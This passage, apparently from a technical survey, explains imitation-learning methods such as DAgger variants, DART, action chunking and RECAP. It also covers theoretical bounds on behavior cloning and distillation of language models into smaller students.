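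Training on the expert's cost-to-go can also fail when the learner is weaker than the expert. Ross and Bagnell imagine two routes to the same destination, a short one along a narrow road with a cliff on either side and a longer one with no cliffs. The expert takes the narrow road safely. No policy available to the learner can stay on it, although some could manage the longer route. AggreVaTe would still train the learner to take the narrow road, because it scores each turn by what the expert could do afterwards, and the learner would eventually fall off.

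## Corrections, added noise and continuous actions in driving and robotics

People find it hard to label states for DAgger because their commands don't move the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain that people steer by feedback, turning the wheel a little, seeing how the car responds and adjusting. Without this feedback, their labels get worse. Raising the mixing weight β lets some of their commands reach the car, but control then switches back and forth between person and learner, and the car seems to respond late. People tend to overcorrect when controls lag, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by chasing its movements. At β = 1 the person has full control, but the method is then just behavioral cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that every task has a good value in between.

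Early policies are also dangerous to run. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) used DAgger to train a simulated humanoid, and the policies run during training earned 80% less reward than the expert. A real robot running such policies could fall and break. Labeling every state also takes a lot of the expert's time.

### Letting the person take over

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the person judges that it is getting into trouble. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control by pressing a button. The computer records the person's actions only during these recoveries, and the engineer adds them to the earlier data and retrains the learner. The person has full control during recording, so they steer as naturally as in an ordinary demonstration.

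Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a one-way road with two lanes, where a stationary car blocked one lane or the other about every 30 meters. The learner received its position, heading and speed, along with the distances to the lane edges and the nearest cars. The researchers trained a first policy by behavior cloning on 10,000 labels, then refined it in five rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger did with the same number of labels. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds. Its β fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.44 in the fifth, so fewer of the person's commands reached the car, and the researchers suspect this made the labels worse. The test was small, with only eight obstacle layouts, but the result is consistent with their argument about feedback.

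DAgger's guarantee does not apply to this method. The proof requires labels for all the states the learner reaches, whereas a human-gated dataset contains only the states from the moment of takeover and the way back. If the person tolerates a small error, it never gets a label. The person must also watch constantly and react quickly, so Kelly and colleagues rule out tasks in which a human can't spot danger in time.

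### Letting the robot call for help

One person cannot watch a whole fleet of robots this closely. In *robot-gated* methods, a program decides when to hand over control. SafeDAgger, an early example, predicts how far the learner's action is from the one the expert would choose, and calls the expert if the gap is large. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that the size of the gap is a poor measure of danger. A gripper can safely stray from the expert's path in empty space, but the same error can ruin a grasp. Other methods call for help in unfamiliar states, so they miss familiar steps that require high precision, such as bringing a fork to someone's mouth.

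In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks a person for help when either the novelty or the risk of its current state exceeds a threshold. The method measures novelty by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and checking how much their actions disagree. It measures risk by training another network to estimate the learner's chance of completing the task from that state. The robot takes back control only when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below a stricter threshold, which prevents rapid switching. The person sets only a budget for how often the robot may ask. With a budget of 1%, each threshold for asking is the value that only 1% of earlier states exceeded.

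Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as C × (L + I), where C is the number of interventions in a run and, for each intervention, L is the time lost in switching and I is the number of actions the person takes. If switching takes 10 steps, five interventions of 20 actions give a burden of 150, while two interventions of 50 actions give 120. The person acts for 100 steps in both cases, so fewer, longer interventions are less of a burden.

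In a study with ten users, each person supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the users' performance on the concentration task by 58%. When the robot could still call for help after training, it succeeded every time in simulated peg insertion and in routing a real cable. Because a person could help, these results don't show how well the robot would do alone.

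### Disturbing the expert

Experts make few mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few recoveries. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) adds random noise to the expert's commands during a demonstration to create errors for the expert to correct. Suppose a person steers straight ahead, but the software turns the wheels three degrees to the left. The car drifts, the person steers back, and the computer records the recovery, even though the learner has never driven.

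With too little noise, the car stays in the middle of the road, and with too much, the person can't do the task. DART therefore matches the noise to the learner's errors. The engineer trains a learner on some demonstrations, measures how far its actions scatter around the expert's, and uses noise of about that size in the next batch. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection*, a 2021 paper that builds on DART, explains the reasoning with a bound on the covariate shift, which is at most T × √(KL/2). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here measures how much the learner's trajectories differ from the disturbed expert's. Matching the noise to the learner's errors makes the trajectories more alike. Measuring the difference exactly would require running the learner, so DART estimates it from the disturbed expert's trajectories.

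On the simulated humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during training, and DART took as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. When people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better than cloning on average. It is also safer than DAgger, because the expert stays in control throughout. But small disturbances mostly produce small recoveries, so if a learner ends up far from the expert's path, like the Mario player stuck against an obstacle, the data may still contain nothing similar.

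Engineers can also add disturbances after the driving is recorded, as Pomerleau did for ALVINN. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of the self-driving car company Waymo did this in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), after finding that cloning 30 million examples of human driving was not enough for a network to handle complex situations. In some examples, they moved the car off its recorded path and fitted a smooth route back. Some of these altered routes led off the road or into other cars, so the team added training penalties for such events. The resulting network handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car. Its input was a simplified overhead drawing of the scene, so the team could change the car's position in the examples without the visual flaws that spoil shifted camera images.

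### When actions are continuous

All these methods require more from the expert than plain demonstrations do, so it matters how badly cloning can fail without them. For continuous actions, such as steering angles or robot arm movements, the T²ε bound is too loose to show this.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the learner's extra cost can grow exponentially with T, even under conditions that look easy. They assume the system is *stable*, meaning the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor at each step, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert always takes the same action in the same state, and its actions change smoothly as the state changes. Let δ be the size of the difference between the learner's and the expert's actions on the expert's states, summed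 over all steps. For some tasks of this kind, enough data can make δ as small as we like, but a learner with a smooth, deterministic policy still has a worst-case extra cost of at least a constant times 1.05^T × δ. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at T = 100 and more than 17,000 at T = 200. The growth stops only at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

The result holds for any method that learns only from the recordings, including cloning and reinforcement learning. Adding the same random noise to the policy's actions in every state doesn't help either.

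The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. In one version of it, the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and x changes as follows:

- System A: next x = 1.2x + 0.3y + action
- System B: next x = −0.95x + 0.3y + action

Without control, both systems settle to zero, though System A does so only because x and y affect each other. The experts in both systems subtract 0.3y to cancel the effect of y. The expert in A also subtracts 1.2x and the expert in B adds 0.95x, so either would return x to zero in one step. But x is always zero in the recordings these equations apply to, so those recordings show how the experts respond to y but not how they respond to x.

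A learner that copies the experts will subtract 0.3y. If a small earlier mistake has left x slightly off zero, a smooth policy responds by adding roughly kx for some number k, so each step multiplies x by 1.2 + k in A, or by −0.95 + k in B. For x to shrink, k must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in A, but between −0.05 and 1.95 in B, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise is k = −0.125, which makes x grow by 7.5% per step in either system. An error of 0.001 then exceeds 1 after 100 steps.

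The learner could have kept both systems stable by doing nothing, but it would not have copied the responses to y. In system A, copying those responses removes the pull from y that kept x under control. The expert could resolve the uncertainty with one label in a state where x isn't zero, and DAgger would collect such labels as soon as the learner drifted.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a simulated system built this way. As training went on, the networks' error on held-out recordings fell, but they controlled the system worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy, since the system settles down by itself. The theorem and the simulation show that cloning can fail even when disturbances die out. Both concern tasks designed to be hard, so we can't tell from them how often real robots meet such conditions.

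### Chunks of actions and wider data

The construction causes failure in policies that are smooth, react only to the current state, and have no randomness that varies with the state. Relaxing any one of these conditions can be enough to avoid the failure. For example, suppose a learner knows that x will double in size at each step, but not whether its sign will also flip each time. The learner can subtract 2x at odd steps and add 2x at even steps. If the sign doesn't flip, x is zero after one step. If it does, x grows fourfold in size at the first step and is zero after the second.

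Robot engineers already use two kinds of policy that relax these conditions. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts a series of actions and the robot executes several of them before observing the state again. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into an action, so the spread of its actions can vary from state to state. Engineers usually justify diffusion policies on the grounds that experts often solve the same task in different ways. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that they may help even when the expert always solves it the same way. In their simulations, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

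Plain cloning also avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread widely enough around the usual path. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable when left alone, the worst-case error can grow like 2^T for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, even if the policy has a memory, acts randomly or changes abruptly. Avoiding this requires changing how the demonstrations are made, or letting the learner interact with the system or the expert.

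*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for both chunking and added noise. In a stable system, long enough chunks keep the learner's total squared error within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's states, for any T. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step when left alone, but a flawed policy multiplies it by five each time it reacts to the state. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation is multiplied by 4.5 each step. If it reacts only once every 20 steps, the deviation is multiplied by 5 × 0.9^20, or about 0.6, over each 20 steps and dies out. The minimum chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. The proof also assumes that the policy would stabilize some model of the system, though that model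 need not be accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, using 100 demonstrations from an expert policy. Success rose sharply when the arm executed slightly longer chunks. Predicting a long series of actions mattered much less than executing several in a row. The theory applies to this arm because the network only sets where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and absorbs disturbances. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller, and chunking performed very badly on it.

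For systems like HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions, as DART does, but keep the noise at a fixed level and leave some demonstrations undisturbed. If the expert can stabilize the system, and both the expert and the system are smooth, the learner's total squared error is at most proportional to T times its error on the mixed data. Because the noise enters through the same motors as the learner's mistakes, it pushes the system furthest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest. The recorded labels have to be the expert's intended actions, since training on the disturbed actions ruined the HalfCheetah learner.

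One batch of these demonstrations, collected without running the learner, worked about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and better than some versions of them on a simulated humanoid. This weakens the case that robots need on-policy data. But the experts in these tests were trained policies that could respond to every disturbance immediately and without fatigue. The researchers also warn that such noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, and they leave open how much repeated interaction would add.

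### Robots that learn from interventions and their own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines several of these ideas in π∗0.6, a model described by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025). It is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It outputs 50 sets of joint and gripper positions per second, in chunks, using a method closely related to diffusion. A robot that takes the full ten minutes allowed for assembling a cardboard box therefore goes through 30,000 sets of positions.

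The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. It then improved the model with a method called RECAP, which has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts, a person watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes, as in HG-DAgger. People also mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
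2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action brings success closer than this network predicted, the action has a positive *advantage*.
3. The policy trains on all the data, including failed attempts, with an extra input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative, using a cutoff set for each task. When the robot works, engineers set this input to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that went well.

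The engineers mark every human correction as positive, whatever the second network predicts. They can repeat the three steps, retraining from the original pretrained model each time so that flaws don't build up.

Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone are unlikely to be enough. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and people can't easily correct subtle things such as overall speed. They note that the theory of DAgger, by contrast, treats the expert's action as correct. This conflicts somewhat with their own rule of marking all corrections as positive, because the policy will then copy a clumsy correction as readily as a good one. The rule makes most sense for large mistakes, where almost any reasonable action by a person is better than what the robot was about to do.

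RECAP more than doubled hourly output in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human interventions. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The robot then folded and labeled about 90% of boxes within the time limit.

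It is hard to say how much of this came from the corrections. In a simpler laundry task, the robot trained on 300 of its own attempts per round, without corrections. Its output rose by 50% over two rounds, and its success rate passed 90%. In another test, the team wanted to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. A robot that already succeeds fairly often can evidently learn a lot from marked attempts alone. Corrections should matter more when a robot rarely succeeds, because its attempts then contain few good actions to learn from.

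Other developers have adopted the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, a July 2026 paper on humanoid robots for shops, adapts RECAP to GR00T, a model with one network for seeing and reasoning and another for controlling movement. Like the original, the adapted version trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, and treats every correction as a good example.

### When the policy learns the wrong cue

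Some failures of cloning seem to have a different cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network given a view of both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking so well in the recordings. A network without the dashboard view has to learn from the road and may drive better, even though it has less information. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the brake go together in those too. The paper proposes training a policy that can work with different subsets of the inputs, then finding the right subset with a few trial runs or questions to the expert.

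Spencer and colleagues classify most such failures as covariate shift, and the example shows why on-policy data can correct them. A network that relies on the light will drive toward a pedestrian while the light is off, and the expert will label that state "brake". If the network brakes by mistake, it will sit on an empty road with the light on, and the expert will label that state "go". In both cases, the light predicts the wrong action. Once the data contain enough of these states, a policy that follows the light fits them badly, unlike one that watches for pedestrians.

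This works only if the learner can observe the real reason for the expert's action. Kelly and colleagues point out that human experts have many sources of information that the learner lacks. If a driver brakes for a siren and the car has no microphone, no number of labels will teach the network to detect the siren. The engineer has to add a sensor or choose an expert who relies only on what the learner can observe.

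Human-gated data may correct this kind of error more slowly than DAgger's labels, which cover the whole time that the learner is driving. Suppose a person takes over to brake for a pedestrian and keeps braking for three seconds, while the computer records ten images per second. The brake light is off in the first image but on in the other 29, where it again predicts the person's action perfectly. Engineers can also make the misleading cue less reliable during training. ChauffeurNet removed the car's past motion from half of the training examples, so that the network could not simply continue whatever the car had been doing.

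## When demonstrations alone are enough, and when interaction still helps

The case for collecting corrections rests largely on the T²ε bound. If errors grow with the square of a task's length, it is worth going to some trouble to have an expert label the learner's own states. Foster and colleagues challenged this in 2024 by proving that plain cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without a single query to the expert. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner's *policy class* Π, the set of all policies it could end up with, contains the expert's policy. Training must also minimize the *log loss*, which is the sum of log(1/p) over all recorded steps, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. Developers already train language models this way. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

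J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Here J is expected total reward instead of cost, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and R is the maximum total reward in one attempt. The bound depends on T only through R. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, R is 1 however long the task takes. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T.

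### How cloning escapes the quadratic bound

The T²ε bound takes the error rate per step as given and calculates the worst damage it can do. Foster and colleagues instead ask how often the learner will disagree with the expert anywhere in a whole trajectory. In the simplest case, every policy in the class is deterministic, and training keeps one that agrees with the expert at every recorded step. Consider a bad policy that would disagree at least once in a fraction ρ of the expert's trajectories. The chance that n demonstrations all fail to expose it is (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−ρn). The class holds at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |Π|e^(−ρn). This falls to δ when

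ρ = log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, ρ is 1.8%. It depends on the number of demonstrated trajectories but not on their length. The learner and expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. A trajectory with a disagreement can lose at most R, so the expected shortfall is at most Rρ.

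Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert somewhere in ρ = 1% of trajectories, with T = 1,000 steps and a reward of up to 1 per step. The shortfall is then at most ρT = 10. The older bound is T²ε, where ε is the learner's error rate per step. If the learner makes one mistake in each affected trajectory, ε is 0.00001 and T²ε is also 10. If it disagrees at every step of those trajectories, ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 10,000, but the loss still cannot exceed 10. Earlier analyses combined the largest ε that n demonstrations allow with the worst damage that a given ε can do, but no policy has both. If T falls to 100 and ρ stays at 1%, one mistake per affected trajectory gives an ε of 0.0001, which is ten times higher, so T²ε falls only tenfold, to 1. This is why a task ten times as long has ten times the loss and not a hundred times.

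In this simple case, minimizing the number of wrong actions works as well as minimizing log loss, but the two differ when training stops short of the best fit. If training on wrong actions leaves an avoidable error rate of ε_opt per step, the learner can lose about RTε_opt. With log loss, an avoidable excess of ε_opt per demonstration adds only about Rε_opt. The log losses along a trajectory sum to the negative log probability of all the expert's actions together, so minimizing the sum fits whole trajectories.

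### What the expert's answers cannot add

A single network that steers at every step, or writes every token, *shares parameters* across steps. Let d = log|Π|, a measure of how much there is to learn. If an engineer trains a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, the class contains every combination of these policies, so d is T times d₁, the value for a single step. The table shows Foster and colleagues' bounds for a task with recoverability u, omitting constants and minor factors.

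| | Cloning, total reward at most R | Cloning, up to 1 per step | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all steps | Rd/n | Td/n | uTd/n |
| A separate policy for each step | RTd₁/n | T²d₁/n | uTd₁/n |

When each step has its own policy and reward, the T² factor returns to cloning's bound, and DAgger regains its advantage in recoverable tasks. DAgger's bound for a single network is better than cloning's only if one mistake lowers the total reward by much less than 1. Some of the best-known results in favor of interaction concern separate policies, but almost everyone who uses imitation learning in practice trains one network.

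DAgger might still do better than its bound, so Foster and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every method. For any n and T, they construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1. On this task, every method falls short of the expert by at least a constant times T/n on average, whether or not it can query the expert. For example, suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place entirely on ice, and the learner doesn't know which of two ways the expert would steer there. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded drives include none on ice. If the expert instead labels 1,000 of the learner's drives, the chance is the same, because the learner's steering doesn't affect whether the road is icy.

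Foster and colleagues prove that, in a constructed task, a learner can benefit enormously from deliberately exploring informative states that the expert never visits. A driver could similarly learn about skids in one session on a skid pan. Neither cloning nor DAgger gains this benefit, because neither looks for such states.

Experts who randomize their actions are harder to copy. An observer needs thousands of examples to tell a driver who takes the left fork 50% of the time from one who takes it 52% of the time, because the uncertainty in a measured frequency shrinks only as 1/√n. With rewards at every step, cloning's worst-case shortfall is about T√(d/n). Getting within 10 points of the expert at T = 1,000 takes about 10,000d demonstrations, compared with 100d for a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on this in general. The number of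 demonstrations needed grows only linearly with T, as it does for a deterministic expert, if no single action can raise or lower the expert's expected total by more than a constant amount.

They tested the theory with neural networks as experts. The learner was a copy of the expert's network with fresh random weights, so the learner's policy class was guaranteed to contain the expert's policy. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, they varied T from 50 to 500 and rescaled rewards so that the expert always earned about 1. The shortfall for a given number of demonstrations barely changed with T. In the Atari game BeamRider, it shrank as T grew, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more examples. Walker2d has continuous actions, for which errors can grow exponentially in the worst case, so the Walker2d result shows only that this task is not such a case.

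In the text experiment, a small GPT-2 model had to complete a string of brackets by closing them in the right order. Here the shortfall did grow with T. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, which increases d, and they cite the larger weights of the experts trained on longer strings. This is plausible, but weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity. Whatever the cause, an engineer with a long text task would also see errors grow with length.

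In Walker2d, a policy's log loss on held-out recordings was a good guide to the reward it earned when it ran. Squared error was less reliable, since some policies with nearly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards.

### A learner too small for its expert

Cloning loses its guarantee if the learner has no policy that matches the expert, which is called *misspecification*. A small language model, for instance, cannot reproduce everything a much larger one does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, by Rohatgi and colleagues, examines how close such a student can get to its teacher. Even the student's best available policy differs from the teacher's by some amount, measured over whole texts. The *approximation factor* is how many times larger than this minimum the difference can be after training on unlimited data. For next-token prediction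 with log loss, it grows roughly as T log W, where W is the largest ratio between the teacher's probability for a token and the student's.

For example, suppose a teacher writes texts of 1,000 tokens and always gives the same text for the same prompt, and the student can learn one of two policies. Policy A copies the teacher exactly on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the other prompt it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 1%. Policy B gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 99.6% on every prompt. The log loss averages 4.6 per text for A and 4.0 for B, so training selects B. Yet A reproduces the teacher's text 99.9% of the time and B only 1.8% of the time, because B can choose a wrong token at any of the 1,000 positions in every text.

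Counting wrong tokens would favor A over B, but it has a similar flaw. A policy that makes exactly one mistake in every text has the same error rate as A, 0.1% per token, but never reproduces a text correctly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a method adds up a separate loss for each step, its approximation factor must grow at least in proportion to T in the worst case. This applies even to forward training, which queries the expert. In the task used for that proof, the best student differs from the teacher by only 2^(−T), so the error is negligible even after multiplying by T. But they also give examples in which ordinary log loss leads to a large error.

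Demonstrations alone contain enough information to avoid the growth. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, achieves a constant factor by comparing pairs of candidate policies by the probability each assigns to whole trajectories, but this is impractical for a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simple family of text models, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant using only the teacher's texts, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. They leave open whether interactive methods other than forward training can do better.

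Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, give a partial answer. They prove that an interactive learner needs to represent only the expert's *value function*, which is the expert's cost-to-go expressed as a reward. For example, a delivery driver may choose between two equally fast routes by some intricate habit. Predicting the choice may take a large network, but a small one can represent the fact that both routes are equally fast. A learner that ignores the habit will use the routes in different situations from the driver, so it may need advice that the recordings don't contain. An interactive learner can ask for that advice. Viano and colleagues also prove that without interaction, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class.

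Their algorithm, OVI, trains the policy for one step at a time. It runs the learner up to that step, asks the expert what to do, and looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every candidate value function. Viano and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide. Interactive methods got 10 rounds of queries, and the others got 10 demonstrations. OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's. DAgger also queried the expert but tried to copy every action, so the benefit required both the queries and the value function.

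*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, October 2026), however, shows that with the right algorithm, a student that sees only the teacher's texts and the teacher's probabilities can match the best guarantee available to one that writes its own texts. The result applies to students trained to minimize *reverse KL*, which measures how improbable the student's choices are under the teacher, averaged over those choices. The analysis covers students whether or not they can match the teacher exactly. Both guarantees depend on how far the student can stray from what is probable under the teacher, which may itself increase with T.

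Liu and colleagues also show how DAgger-style training can fail. In a two-step task, a bad policy often visits a state that the good policy would handle badly but would almost never reach. If training starts with the bad policy, the data it collects make the good policy look worse, so training never switches to the good one. Their remedy gives less weight to states that the candidate policy would rarely reach.

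Interaction can also provide less information than a demonstration. If a teacher always writes the same word from a vocabulary of 50,000, one demonstration reveals it. A student that proposes words and sees only the probability the teacher assigns to each may try thousands before finding it. Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of feedback can require far more data, and that the problem disappears if the teacher reveals its probabilities for every word. Misspecification removes the guarantee for ordinary cloning, but querying the expert does not always fix this.

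### An expert who makes mistakes

Foster and colleagues compare the learner with the expert as recorded, including its mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, set the harder goal of matching how the expert would act without mistakes. At each step, their noisy expert follows the correct policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2), even if the learner knows the noise distribution exactly.

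If η is 1% and any mistake counts, 37% of 100-step demonstrations are free of mistakes. At 1,000 steps, only about one in 23,000 is. Suppose a mistake takes the expert somewhere that reveals nothing about the correct path. Then only the few demonstrations still on that path near the end show what to do there. An interactive learner can follow the correct path itself and ask for a label at each step. The label at step 1,000 is then right 99% of the time, as at step 1, and the learner can find the correct action by taking the most common of several labels.

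Sriraman and colleagues prove that interaction reduces the exponential growth to at most T². If the correct policy is deterministic and the noise is moderate and spread over many actions, the number of rounds needn't grow with T, even when the learner doesn't know the noise level. One of their algorithms, NAIL, keeps a weight for every candidate policy, runs the weighted mixture, and raises the weights of policies that predict the noisy expert's labels well.

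The exponential result depends on the expert making mistakes and not correcting them. When a driver drifts toward the shoulder and steers back, the recording contains the kind of recovery that DART adds noise to produce. The theorem is most relevant to a teacher whose early error spoils everything it writes afterwards.

Sriraman and colleagues built such a teacher for one experiment, in which a small language model added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The noisy version had a 20% chance of writing a random token at each step, and after the first error all its remaining tokens were random. Cloning learned fastest when the teacher was clean. When the teacher was noisy, cloning learned nothing even after more than a million interactions' worth of data, while practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. *On-policy distillation*, in which a teacher scores text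 that the student has generated, also learned nothing in its standard form. That form samples the student's tokens at random, whereas NAIL always has the student write its most probable token, so querying the teacher was not enough if the student's random choices kept taking it off the correct path.

The researchers also trained a student with 270 million parameters on grade-school math problems, using a teacher with 1 billion. They made the teacher noisy by raising its *temperature*, which makes improbable tokens more likely. At the normal temperature, the teacher solved 60% of the problems, and every interactive method clearly beat cloning. Misspecification may well explain this, since the student was much smaller. At the high temperature, the teacher solved none, and only one version of NAIL taught the student anything. A teacher that gets every answer wrong is an extreme case, so we can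 infer little from this result about teachers that make occasional mistakes.

Developers often use on-policy distillation when the teacher is a version of the student that has had further training with reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation still beats cloning in this setting. Misspecification cannot explain why, because the two models share an architecture and the student should be able to represent the teacher's policy, but noise in the teacher might. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that such teachers are noisy because their training has not fully converged, but they don't measure how noisy real teachers are.

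### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

In Foster and colleagues' comparison, labeling all T states of a learner's run counts the same as recording one demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, by Li and Zhang, instead counts each labeled state separately. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert to label it, and updates the policy. If the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it, Stagger's shortfall after N labels is at most about uTd/N.

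Suppose one such label costs as much as C recorded steps of a demonstration. N labels would then cost as much as CN/T demonstrations, with which cloning's shortfall would be about RTd/(CN). Stagger has the better bound if C is less than R/u. If T = 1,000, each step earns up to 1 point (so R = 1,000) and u = 5, a label from the learner's own run is worth up to 200 recorded steps. In a pass-or-fail task where one mistake can make success impossible, R and u are both 1, so interaction has no advantage unless its labels are cheaper than recorded steps. If no mistake in such a task lowers the expert's chance of success by more than five percentage points, u is 0.05 and a label is worth up to 20 recorded steps.

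These labels are useful because they are varied. A thousand images from separate drives show far more situations than a thousand consecutive images from one drive, which mostly repeat each other. But Stagger needs a new run for every label, and Li and Zhang don't count the time or effort that runs take. This makes sense in a fast simulator but not for a robot that takes ten minutes to assemble a box. They tested Stagger on four simulated bodies with T = 1,000, and on several of them it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

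Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, starts with demonstrations, discards every policy that disagrees with them, and runs Stagger on the rest. They illustrate the benefit with a car on a cliff road, where any wrong action sends the car over the edge. The expert occasionally moves onto a safe slope beside the road, where a wrong action takes the car to a rest area. The expert never visits the rest area, and a learner that doesn't know how to leave it stays there until the drive ends.

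The demonstrations never include the rest area, so cloning can avoid getting stuck there only by learning the right action in nearly every state on the slope. Stagger starts with no training on the road and keeps driving off the cliff before it can learn much. Warm-Stagger learns the road from a modest number of demonstrations, enters the rest area by mistake, and queries the expert about how to leave. Li and Zhang prove that, in a task of this kind, Warm-Stagger can match the expert using an amount of expert effort with which either method alone would still lose a constant fraction of the available reward. In their simulation, cloning still performed poorly when its demonstrations covered 80% of the states on the slope, because none showed how to leave the rest area.

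The combination also worked in less contrived tasks. When each interactive label was counted as two recorded steps, Warm-Stagger with a suitable number of demonstrations outperformed either method alone on the four simulated bodies.

### Small students, human experts and self-trained models

The case for interaction is strongest when a small language model copies a large one. The student almost certainly cannot represent the teacher, and the teacher may also make mistakes. Labels also take little compute, because a model can score a finished text in one pass but has to write its own text one token at a time. The math experiment by Sriraman and colleagues is consistent with this, since every interactive method beat cloning there even with the clean teacher.

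Training on the student's own text assumes that the teacher can give useful feedback on it. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (May 2026) describes how this can fail in long answers. As the student's text drifts away from anything the teacher would write, the teacher's feedback on later tokens loses its value, so the student doesn't improve at those positions and keeps drifting. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters benefited least from the best-performing of several teachers. Cloning also needs a teacher that suits the student. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small students don't consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning, and do better with shorter ones from smaller teachers.

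With human demonstrators, some conditions favor demonstrations alone and others favor interaction. People see and hear things that a robot's sensors miss, so the learner often cannot represent what they do. They are also inconsistent and make mistakes, but they usually correct those mistakes, which makes the exponential result for noisy experts less relevant. Their time is expensive, and they label worse when their commands don't move the car, so C is high and interactive labels may be noisier than demonstrations. The cost analysis therefore favors an approach like Warm-Stagger, with demonstrations for the ordinary parts of the task and corrections for states the expert never visits. HG-DAgger already works roughly this way, and it collects corrections in continuous stretches, which may cost less than labeling the same states one at a time.

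A frontier model trained on its own filtered outputs comes closest to the conditions under which cloning is enough. In this method, the model attempts many tasks, a program keeps the attempts that succeed, and the model trains on those. The expert it copies is the model itself, restricted to its successes. If p(a) is the model's original probability of writing token a in some state, its probability among the successful attempts is

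p(a) × (chance of success after writing a) / (chance of success before writing it).

If the model chooses equally often between two approaches that succeed 90% and 30% of the time, 75% of the successful attempts use the better one. To copy this policy exactly, the network has to distinguish the better approach from the worse one. It may not always be able to, but the gap between the network and the policy it copies should be much smaller than the gap between a small student and a large teacher. The expert is also random, which slows learning, but Foster and colleagues' lower bound implies that interaction does not fix this in general.

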